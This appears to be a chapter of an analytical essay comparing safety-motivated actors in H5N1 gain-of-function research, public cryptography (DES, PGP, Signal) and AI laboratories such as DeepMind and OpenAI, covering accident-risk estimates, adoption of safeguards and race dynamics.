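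In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) disputed that these experiments would help people develop vaccines or recognize dangerous strains. Experimenters can try only a few of the ways a virus might become transmissible, so a vaccine made against their strain might not match the strain that emerges naturally. Vaccine developers had also pointed out that they make vaccines without a detailed understanding of how a virus spreads. And the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes, so a mutation that makes one strain more dangerous may not have that effect in another.

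Surveillance was also too thin and too slow for such warnings to be of much use. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of severe bird flu, nearly all H5N1, affecting over five million birds. In that time, one of the two main public databases received about 1,400 H5N1 sequences from birds, and most were more than eight months old when they became public. Another bird flu, H7N9, had already infected people and could spread between ferrets in its natural form. That was stronger evidence of danger than any comparison with an engineered virus could provide, yet most live-bird markets in China stayed open.

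These figures suggest that in 2014 faster sequencing and a willingness to close markets would have done more good than a longer list of mutations. The figures are old, though, and a government's failure to act on a warning does not make it worthless. Lipsitch wrote in Scientific American in 2015 that attempts to predict pandemic risk had never identified a dangerous strain before it caused a pandemic.

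Critics also had to show that researchers could learn enough in safer ways. Lipsitch and Galvani proposed studying isolated viral proteins, comparing natural viruses, and developing vaccines that protect against many kinds of flu. They conceded that fully understanding transmission would eventually require studying whole viruses, but thought researchers could learn much of it from seasonal strains, to which people already have some immunity.

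Defenders answer that nobody can predict what research will find. Scientists for Science argued that this makes the risks and benefits difficult to compare. Epstein accepts the argument for ordinary research, where failure wastes only money and effort, but not for research that could start a pandemic, because an unspecified future benefit could then justify any risk. When the 2026 ban appeared, the American Society for Microbiology said it would "impede our ability as a nation" to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The ban covers far more than the H5N1 experiments, so it may impede the response to outbreaks even if banning those experiments alone would not.

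### How likely is an accident?

Lipsitch and Galvani started from an estimate that American laboratories at the second-highest containment level have two accidental infections for every 1,000 years that a laboratory operates. Ten such laboratories working for ten years would total 100 laboratory-years, so the chance of at least one infection would be 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18 percent. They also cited estimates that an infected worker has at least a 10 percent chance of starting an extensive outbreak, which would give the whole programme about a 2 percent chance of causing one.

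Other estimates use different units, but most can be converted into the chance of a pandemic in a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Annual chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014 | One laboratory | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, 2014 | One laboratory | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Lynn Klotz, using data to 2017 | One laboratory | About 1 in 2,800 |
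| Gryphon Scientific, 2016 | All such work in the United States | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Fouchier, 2015 | Work under his laboratory's safeguards | 1 in 33 billion |

The first row treats any extensive outbreak as a pandemic. The second and last rows come from *Gain-of-Function Research*. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The third row averages out Klotz's estimate that 14 laboratories had a 2.5 percent chance of causing a pandemic over five years, which Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports the estimate that Gryphon, a consultancy, made for the US government during the funding pause.

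The critics' three estimates are close together but not independent, because all three rely on past accidents in high-containment laboratories. Fouchier objected that those accidents were weak evidence about his own laboratory. He wrote in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets* (2015) that his staff were highly trained, handled animals in pairs, worked with closed cabinets and had all received an H5N1 vaccine. The American record also gives him some support. Laboratories handling the most tightly regulated germs and toxins reported 11 infections between 2004 and 2010, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*.

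Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, acknowledged that none of the reported American infections in those years was viral. But by a standard rule of thumb, if there are no accidents in 1,000 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. They added that laboratory infections had occurred in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan, and that laboratories everywhere under-report them.

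Fouchier was right that good safeguards lower the risk, but his figure is too small to be believable. It leaves almost no room for a precaution to fail in a way nobody foresaw. Even a one-in-a-million chance each year of such a failure leading to a pandemic would be 33,000 times as large as his entire estimate. The 2014 accidents involved unforeseen failures of precautions at institutions that also had strict rules.

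Gryphon's range is the best single estimate because the firm was working for neither side, but its highest figure is 50 times its lowest. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, two of the firm's scientists, called for much more basic research on how accidents happen.

Laboratories could also reduce the risk without waiting for a better estimate. Cohen and colleagues simulated what would happen if one worker caught a virus resembling the original strain of SARS-CoV-2. Without routine testing, the infection caused an outbreak of at least 50 people in 42 percent of runs. Weekly testing cut that chance to between 20 and 30 percent, depending on how good the test was and how quickly infected workers isolated. Routine testing is still not standard practice.

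### Imitation, and who changed the norms

Two teams did the disputed work in 2011, and by Klotz's count 14 laboratories were doing similar flu research by 2017. Some of this growth was deliberate. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) describes letters in which 22 virologists announced their interest in extending the experiments to H7N9, for much the same reasons others had given for H5N1. The original papers had shown that the experiment could succeed and that leading journals would publish it. New outbreaks of bird flu would have drawn some laboratories into the field anyway, so the count does not show how many were following Fouchier and Kawaoka. Laboratories that took up the first teams' methods did not necessarily adopt their precautions, and Lipsitch and Galvani warned that published results could help laboratories with weaker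 safeguards do the same work.

The researchers changed little about their own norms. Their pause was voluntary and temporary, and the papers that had prompted it appeared in full. Critics had more lasting influence, since every later set of American rules included their idea that somebody should weigh the risk of a pandemic before funding an experiment. But they needed officials to act on it, and officials did so most decisively after the 2014 accidents and under a president who wanted a ban. The American rules apply mainly to federally funded work. Institutions that take federal money must now report their privately funded experiments of this kind, but stopping those experiments would require new legislation or regulations. For laboratories abroad that take no American money, the policy can only encourage restraint.

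## Cryptography: building strong encryption to change what everyone uses

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. People who build it usually want others to copy them, because a message stays private only if the sender and the recipient both use the system. By contrast, when other laboratories copied the H5N1 experiments, they added to the risk of an accident.

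Most of these builders were not strictly safety-motivated entrants. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own, thought public encryption was dangerous but helped design it anyway. The campaigners and programmers who came later feared surveillance rather than encryption. But they also built something to change what everyone else used, and they succeeded far more than the physicists or the virologists.

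### Why governments called it a munition

Until the 1970s serious cryptography belonged almost entirely to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Governments wanted to keep it that way because their spies read foreign messages and their police tapped telephones. Governments also had no good way to separate civilian from military encryption. In *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* (2002), Diffie and Landau pointed out that a system able to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can protect a top-secret message equally well. The United States therefore classed encryption as a munition. Exporters needed individually approved licences, and the State Department relied mainly on the NSA's advice about what to control.

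No American law restricted encryption at home, but the export rules had much the same effect. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building a stronger version for Americans was expensive, and it made foreign customers aware that they were getting something worse. Under a 1992 deal, companies could easily export some products with keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer could break in about a month. Even such weak encryption would have hampered intelligence agencies if many people had used it, because an agency scanning the world's traffic has only a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording.

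### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited proposals for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. It judged IBM's the best and asked the NSA to help evaluate it. A good public cipher would protect American banks and agencies from Soviet eavesdropping, but foreign governments could use it too. The cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Its key was shorter than IBM had wanted, but its substitution tables were more resistant to attack than outsiders knew.

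The weaker part of DES was its key. IBM had favoured 64 bits and the NSA 48, and they settled on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 256 times fewer possibilities to try than a 64-bit key. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) describes this more mildly, saying that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient." Most of the scientists the committee's staff consulted thought DES would be secure enough for five to ten years. One participant in a 1976 workshop had predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every key within a day.

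The stronger part was the S-boxes, eight tables that each replace six bits of the message with four. IBM's designers knew by 1974 of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES combines both messages with the same key bits, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. If a given difference going into an S-box often produces one particular difference coming out, the attacker can predict how the difference will change over the cipher's 16 rounds of scrambling. Pairs that match the prediction reveal parts of the key.

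Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, finally disclosed how he and his IBM colleagues had defended against differential cryptanalysis. For any input difference, they allowed no more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs to give the same output difference, so the attacker's prediction has at most a one-in-four chance of holding at each S-box the difference reaches. They also arranged the connections so that a difference would reach an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round. Because these chances multiply, the attacker needs more than 100 trillion chosen messages, or over a million gigabytes of text.

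Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Coppersmith credits IBM, and the Senate committee concluded that the NSA had helped with the S-boxes only "indirectly." But in 2011 Dickie George, a senior NSA official who had evaluated DES in the 1970s, told a security conference, "We had to change the S-boxes" (Route Fifty, *NSA reveals its secret*, 2011). George said the change was meant to make the cipher stronger, so on either account the secret work on the S-boxes improved the cipher.

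IBM and the NSA did not explain the tables, because the explanation would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers. Biham and Shamir, who had rediscovered the attack independently, wrote in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that IBM's team had kept it secret for 18 years. Meanwhile, outsiders saw a spy agency shorten the key and help with tables that nobody would justify. They could work out how much the shorter key weakened the cipher, but they could not tell whether the tables hid a defence or a trapdoor. The NSA had expected some distrust, and George said the agency decided early on not to submit a cipher of its own because few people would have trusted it.

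The distrust had some basis, since the NSA did later put a backdoor in a different standard, the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. People also distrusted the unexplained "seed" numbers that the NSA supplied for elliptic-curve standards issued in 2000, until October 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traced them to timestamps fed into an ordinary random-number generator. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reproduced the method and judged that it left too little choice for planting a backdoor.

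By helping with DES, the NSA also sped up the growth of public cryptography, which it had feared. George credited the standard with stimulating a community of cryptographers outside government, after which the agency no longer had a monopoly. Schneier, in *The Legacy of DES*, writes that the earliest cryptographers in universities got their start by attacking DES or puzzling over what the NSA had changed in it. The NSA could not have prevented public cryptography by staying out, because banks would have wanted encryption anyway and IBM already had a cipher to sell them. But its involvement gave everyone the same well-designed cipher to study.

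### A machine built to break the standard

In the 1990s, American officials claimed that a multimillion-dollar network of computers would need several months to read one DES message. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, built a machine to prove them wrong. It connected an ordinary personal computer to a large array of custom chips. The machine took less than a year to build and cost less than $250,000. In July 1998 it found the key to a contest message in 56 hours. The previous record, set by tens of thousands of computers working together, was 39 days.

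The machine tried about 88 billion keys a second, so trying all 72 quadrillion would have taken nine and a half days. The EFF was somewhat lucky to find the right key after trying about a quarter of them. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* gives an average search time of about 4.5 days and a cost of about $130,000, which may cover only the chips. On average, the same machine would have found a 48-bit key, the length the NSA wanted, in about half an hour, and a 64-bit key in more than three years. In January 1999 the machine and nearly 100,000 networked computers together cut the record to 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF, 1999).

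Like the H5N1 researchers, the EFF had created a danger to warn people about it, and it published the complete design. It used a printed book because posting the design online might have broken the export laws. But people who relied on DES could protect themselves by switching to triple DES, a version with a longer key that academics had proposed in 1985 and some users had already adopted. The EFF probably gave little help to the most capable eavesdroppers, since by the mid-1990s many people believed that the NSA could already break DES this way.

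NIST had opened a public competition to replace DES in 1997, a year before the DES-cracking machine appeared, but the machine made it much harder to argue for keeping DES. In *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review*, Schneier hoped the competition would produce a standard that cryptographers endorsed and that was "not subject to NSA tampering." Entrants had to publish their designs, and rival teams tried to break them. In 2000 NIST chose a cipher by two Belgians, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard the following year, with keys of 128 to 256 bits. One lesson others took from the faults of DES was that a cipher's designers should explain their choices in public.

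### PGP and the end of export controls

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, in June 1991. He hurried to finish it because a Senate crime bill included wording that might have required companies to give the government access to private messages. "We knew we had to change the facts on the ground," he recalls on the website of the Internet Hall of Fame. His essay *Why I Wrote PGP* compares encryption to envelopes. If most people sent postcards, anyone who used an envelope would look suspicious, but nearly everyone uses envelopes, so using one raises no suspicion. Likewise, PGP could do its job only if many other people encrypted their email too.

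PGP quickly spread abroad, and the US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years. He denied putting the program on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996. In September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would lift most of its export controls on encryption. From January 2000 companies could export retail products with encryption of any strength.

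Zimmermann (2001) believed that the investigation had helped ignite the controversy that ended the restrictions. Diffie and Landau point mainly to the internet, which made businesses need encryption, and to open-source software, to which foreign programmers could easily add it. They credit neither PGP nor the EFF's machine. European governments had also turned against the controls after learning how much the United States was eavesdropping on them, and a bill to loosen the rules was heading for a vote in the House of Representatives. PGP may well have contributed, since it was an early example of strong encryption that export officials could not recall. But with so much commercial pressure, the controls would probably have ended at about the same time without it.

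PGP also failed to make encryption normal. In his Senate testimony, Zimmermann (1996) called it the worldwide standard for encrypted email, but most people never encrypted their email. PGP's users had to obtain and check one another's keys, which few people would do for an ordinary message.

### Signal and the billion users of WhatsApp

Signal's developers removed the trouble of exchanging keys by having phones do it automatically. Moxie Marlinspike, an American cryptographer, founded Open Whisper Systems in 2013, and the small group relied largely on grants and donations. Its protocol, the set of rules by which two phones agree on keys, provides end-to-end encryption, so not even the company carrying a message can read it. The phones keep replacing their keys, so a thief who steals one can read very little of the conversation. The group published the protocol for anyone to check or use.

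In November 2014 Open Whisper Systems announced that it was building the protocol into WhatsApp, which Facebook had just bought. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished turning it on for all its users, about a billion people, who did not have to install anything or understand encryption keys. Facebook Messenger and Google's Allo added the protocol as an option later that year, and Skype did so in 2018. Google began using it in its Messages app in 2020, and Messenger started making it the default in December 2023. By 2025 WhatsApp alone had more than three billion monthly users. Optional encryption has proved less durable. In March 2026 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would remove encrypted chats from Instagram in May because few people had turned them on.

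Signal has continued to improve the protocol. A large quantum computer could break the mathematics that phones have traditionally used to agree on keys, and an eavesdropper can store messages today and read them once such a computer exists. In September 2023 Signal added a second, quantum-resistant method to the start of each conversation, so that an attacker would have to break both. Five months later Apple announced quantum-resistant encryption for iMessage, which uses its own protocol. Apple published a ranking that put iMessage a level above Signal, because iMessage would also renew the quantum-resistant keys during a conversation. Signal announced in October 2025 that it would do the same. The companies were publicly competing on safety, though Apple had surely begun its work before Signal's announcement, and both were responding to years of government preparation for quantum computers.

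The evidence that Signal caused WhatsApp to adopt its protocol is unusually direct. WhatsApp named the protocol in its technical documentation, and Signal's developers spent about a year and a half helping WhatsApp install it. It is less clear whether WhatsApp would have encrypted its messages anyway. Cade Metz reported in *Wired* in 2016 that its founders had started adding encryption in 2013 and redoubled their efforts after Marlinspike contacted them the next year. Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance had made customers more interested in privacy, and Apple had offered end-to-end encryption in iMessage since 2011. WhatsApp would therefore probably have adopted some form of encryption without Signal, but later and perhaps of lower quality.

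Signal won over WhatsApp by offering free, well-tested encryption to founders who already wanted it. It had few users of its own and did not succeed by taking WhatsApp's customers or staff, the method the race-to-the-top theory would suggest. One of the founders, Brian Acton, later left WhatsApp and put $50 million into a new Signal Foundation.

### The objection from police and child-protection bodies

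Many police forces and child-protection organisations think this success did harm. In October 2019 American, British and Australian ministers asked Facebook to delay encrypting Messenger. They wrote that in 2018 Facebook had sent 16.8 million reports of suspected online child abuse to America's National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The centre expected about 70 percent of these reports to disappear if Facebook could no longer see what its users sent. British police estimated that Facebook's reports in one year had led to more than 2,500 arrests in Britain and helped them protect almost 3,000 children.

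Reports to the centre from all companies fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, Messenger's first year of default encryption. More than half of the drop came from a new way of grouping related reports, but the number of incidents still fell by about seven million. Encryption probably caused some of that fall, and there is no evidence that abuse itself fell by a similar amount.

Defenders reply that criminals and foreign spies could also use any opening made for the police. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies, the US government's cybersecurity agency advised senior officials to use end-to-end encrypted messaging apps such as Signal. Nobody has a common measure for comparing the crimes police miss with the conversations kept from spies. The objection to encryption seems strongest for social networks, where strangers can search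 for children, and weaker for services that mostly connect people who already have each other's telephone numbers.

### Why copying helped

Encryption is mainly defensive. Encrypting one person's messages doesn't make anyone else's phone less secure, whereas a country that copies an atomic bomb can threaten its neighbours. Open Whisper Systems had no profits to protect and wanted its Signal protocol to spread, so it lost nothing when a far larger company adopted it. The laboratories that repeated the H5N1 experiments could copy the method without the safeguards, but Signal's protocol is itself the safeguard, so a company that copies it correctly gets the protection too.

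Being first also did not bring decisive power. A company that encrypted its messages a year before its rivals could not use that lead to stop them from catching up, and a late rival could still protect its users fully. Developers could therefore publish their designs and wait for critics to find the flaws, which would have helped the enemy in a weapons race.

The EFF's machine was an offensive tool, but the arithmetic of key length favoured the people whose encryption it threatened. Adding one bit to a key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. The machine broke DES in 56 hours, but it would need, on average, more than four billion times the age of the universe to break a 128-bit key.

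## DeepMind: a safety-minded founder inside a large company

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed computer games, started DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand. Google bought the company in 2014. The founders hoped to use a lead in AGI to be careful. They expected such a lead to matter far more than a lead in encrypting messages, which gave a company no lasting power over its rivals.

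Legg was the most outspoken about the danger. NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* quotes a 2011 interview in which he called AI the "number 1 risk for this century." He guessed that the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI was perhaps 5 percent, perhaps 50, and said nobody had a good estimate. He told TIME that many people found the subject "completely bonkers," so he used to raise it to see how they reacted.

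Hassabis talked more about the benefits. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes him faltering on a California stage in August 2010 before he admitted that he wanted to build AGI. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis writes that he has worked on AGI all his life because he thought it would be hugely beneficial if people built it responsibly. DeepMind is therefore only partly a case of joining the race to make it safer.

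DeepMind also had no close rival. When it started, "almost nobody was working in AI," Hassabis said in an interview transcribed by Versolexis. The belief that AGI was coming anyway rested on forecasts, whereas the physicists of 1939 knew that Germany had uranium and good laboratories. In one such forecast, at the end of 2011, Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year.

### The plan to slow down near the end

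DeepMind planned to get far enough ahead to be able to slow down when AGI was near. Hassabis described this plan on the company's podcast in 2022. He had always imagined that in a "gray zone" before AGI, developers would stop pushing performance and study their systems in minute detail, perhaps proving mathematically what the systems could and could not do. He wanted the world's best scientists to help, and had already mentioned the idea to the mathematician Terence Tao.

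He gave this account twelve years after founding the company, and may have made the plan sound more definite than it had been. But Elon Musk, an early DeepMind investor who later co-founded its competitor OpenAI, had understood the company's intentions in a similar way. In a 2016 email, which became public through his lawsuit against OpenAI, he complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy." Musk was not a fair judge, and Hassabis has described his ideal more gently, as an international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Both descriptions are of one careful project instead of many competing ones.

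In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the level of safety a leader can maintain is its lead divided by its rival's enmity. DeepMind's plan therefore depended on a long lead and on other capable people trusting whoever controlled the company. After 2014 Google was partly in control, and distrust of Google was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI in 2015.

### The sale to Google and its conditions

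Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. According to 9to5Google, DeepMind could have stayed independent, but Google offered computing power and steady funding. The founders asked for two main safeguards in return. Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board, and Hassabis said publicly in 2015 that the deal also barred any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology.

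Hodson reported a stronger safeguard in a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine *1843*. A person familiar with the deal told him that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. If DeepMind ever built AGI, an ethics board would control it. Futurism described the board as being under Hassabis and his original team, not Google. Neither company has published the contract, so these details depend on one anonymous source.

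An ethics board with outside members seems to have met only once. The journalist Parmy Olson reports in *Supremacy* (2024), her book about DeepMind and OpenAI, that the board met in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and that Google then dropped it, partly because Musk was backing a competitor. It is unclear whether this was the board described in the contract.

### The bid for independence

The founders then looked for a legal structure that Google could not override. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, they told employees they planned to separate from Google. They considered several options, including a partial spinout and a structure that non-profit groups use. According to Olson's reporting in *The Wall Street Journal*, they reasoned that no single company should control such a powerful technology.

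They had little to bargain with. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Google had also begun to take over parts of the business. In November 2018 it announced that it would absorb the DeepMind team that made a medical app for British hospitals, and the outside panel that had reviewed the team's work closed down.

DeepMind's founders had spent years trying to get independent oversight of Google, but Google ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work from then on.

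In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) presents the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind. Hassabis took charge of the combined unit and wrote in the announcement, "We need to work with greater speed" (Google DeepMind, 2023). The merger gave him more power inside Google than ever before, but also made him responsible for Google's competing products.

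Google next dropped its ban on military use. Since 2018 its published principles had ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter urging Google to end its military contracts. In February 2025 Google instead removed both exclusions from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, citing global competition and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. That December the Pentagon gave its staff access to Gemini, Google DeepMind's model.

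Of the conditions reportedly set in 2014, the ban on military use no longer holds, and no independent ethics board is known to exist. Google DeepMind has internal safety councils, one of them led by Legg, but they answer to the company. Nobody outside the company can say whether the agreement about control of AGI is still legally in force. If it is, it has had no visible effect on who runs the laboratory. The founders also wanted to stay in London, and the headquarters is still there.

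In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the change followed model delays and a string of prominent departures. According to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026), he wanted time to focus on the big picture. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis no longer directs the work he once planned to pause, though he may still have a good deal of influence.

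### Money, talent and a published recipe

DeepMind had no product when Google bought it, so the price encouraged investors and researchers to think that AGI research could be profitable. DeepMind also bid up salaries. Cade Metz reported in *The New York Times* that it spent $138 million on about 400 staff in 2016, or about $345,000 each. People it had trained or employed later started competitors. Suleyman co-founded Inflection and then took over Microsoft's consumer AI, while Arthur Mensch left to co-found Mistral in France.

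But the boom had begun without DeepMind. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google bought its inventors' start-up the next year. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in December 2013. In 2017 researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, none of them at DeepMind, published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Hassabis told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was "maybe the start of the modern AI era," but there is at least as good a case for starting with image recognition or the transformer.

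DeepMind's clearest contribution to acceleration was a March 2022 paper showing that developers had been making language models too large and training them on too little text. Its researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion adjustable parameters, on about four times as much text as their earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion. Training each model took the same amount of computing, yet Chinchilla did better on nearly every test and was cheaper to run. Meta drew on the finding when it designed its LLaMA models. Others would probably have discovered it before long, since it needed only patience and a large budget for experiments, but publishing it made it available to DeepMind's rivals eight months before ChatGPT appeared.

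DeepMind did hold some things back. In September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot that could cite evidence for its answers, but did not release it. Google had also been slow to release its own chatbot, LaMDA, so ordinary corporate caution may explain the restraint as much as the founders' views do. The restraint ended when OpenAI released a chatbot and Google hurried to catch up. Hassabis told *The Guardian* in 2025 that, given the choice, he would have left AI in the laboratory longer and done more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* recounts that Google's recovery then put pressure on OpenAI, which declared a "code red."

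### AlphaGo and China

AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Two months later China's government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, popularised the story of these events in *AI Superpowers* (2018). He called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, and wrote that more than 280 million people in China had watched the match against Lee Sedol.

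Some of AlphaGo's influence on China is documented. In 2017 Paul Mozur reported in *The New York Times* that two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI said Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on the country's politicians. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, found that the army had held high-level seminars on what AlphaGo meant for warfare. These reports show that officials paid attention to the match, but China might have developed an AI strategy without it.

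The order of events suggests that China would have had a national AI plan even without AlphaGo. In July 2015, eight months before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the Chinese government's "Internet Plus" policy already listed AI among its priorities. A three-year plan for AI followed in May 2016, probably too soon after the match for officials to have started it from scratch. AlphaGo's later defeat of Ke Jie is an even weaker explanation, because the science minister had already said in March 2017 that a national plan was being prepared. Chinese planners could also have been responding to the AI research strategy that the White House published in October 2016. AlphaGo probably raised the priority of a policy already under way, and may have brought it forward by some months.

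DeepMind chose Go because it was a hard test of its methods, and played in public because a win would be good for science and publicity. It did not mean to start a contest between states, but showing the world how far ahead it was almost inevitably gave others a reason to catch up.

### What others adopted

DeepMind's most widely copied safety research also made AI more useful. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, including Legg and Dario Amodei, published a way to train a system on human preferences instead of a hand-written score. A person repeatedly watched two short clips of the system's behaviour and chose the better one. A second program learned to predict these choices, and the system learned to behave in ways that the program rated highly. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task that is hard to write a score for.

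The researchers wanted systems to pursue what people actually want. OpenAI later used the same approach to turn language models into helpful assistants, including ChatGPT, and nearly every developer has since used some version of it. Rivals helped write the paper and then built on it, which is strong evidence of adoption. But n and a in the break-even condition can rise together, because a method that makes a system more obedient also makes it easier to sell.

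There is less clear evidence that other practices spread from one laboratory to another. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its version of a frontier safety policy, came out in May 2024, after Anthropic's and OpenAI's. In April 2025 DeepMind researchers, including Legg, published a 145-page paper on how they and other laboratories should prevent severe harm from AGI. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the paper did not explain how AGI might cause human extinction. In 2026 Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind argued, in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, that developers should keep AI systems' written reasoning readable so that people can check it for deception.

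Hassabis and Legg direct the new DeepMind Institute with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. The founders can use the institute to argue for caution, but it doesn't give them the power to require it. According to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), the institute's essays "should not be read as Google's official view."

### How near the founders think AGI is

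By late 2026 Google DeepMind was one of three leading developers, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, without a lead long enough to allow a pause. Its founders thought that AGI was close. In March 2025 Hassabis expected it in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports from an interview with *The Wall Street Journal* that by October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, or by about the end of 2029 at the latest. His standard for AGI is a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which could have worked out Einstein's discoveries of 1905 from what scientists knew in 1901.

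In 2011, according to TIME, Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and in April 2025 Fortune reported that 2028 was still his median forecast. According to Constantin, Legg told the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that it was too early to declare that anybody had achieved AGI.

If these forecasts are right, the gray zone has arrived or soon will. Hassabis still wants to slow down at that point, but he now wants an outside body to arrange it. In his July essay, he writes that developers are "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and that progress is outpacing their understanding. He proposes an American standards body, funded mainly by industry, that would test the most capable models before release. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days ahead. Passing the tests could later become a condition of selling in the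 United States, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that the leaders of the other major laboratories broadly agreed, and that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year. In the October interview, however, he said it was a mistake to regulate something people did not yet fully understand, and that bad rules would do more harm than none. The two positions are compatible if he objects to fixed laws but accepts tests that experts keep revising. But companies can ignore a voluntary scheme, and the competition he describes gives them a reason to do so.

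Legg told the *Financial Times* in September that Amodei's call to slow the release of frontier models was "worth considering." Pichai, who has the final say over Google's models, had told staff in August that "we have to accelerate all this work."

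## OpenAI: founded to counter Google, and followed by new rivals

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, largely because they did not want Google to build AGI first. Musk later sued OpenAI, and the litigation made public many of the founders' emails, which are a better guide to their reasoning than what OpenAI told the press at the time.

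### "Someone other than Google"

In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. On 25 May he emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not" (*OpenAI Email Archives*). If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the fifty or so best researchers, pay them like start-up employees and give the technology to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

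In his email, Altman goes from "coming anyway" to "we should build it" in a few lines, without offering evidence that Google was about to build AGI. Google was a real competitor, with more money and more leading researchers than anyone else. But eleven years later it had still not built a system that everyone accepts as AGI, so the danger was much further off than a Manhattan Project would suggest.

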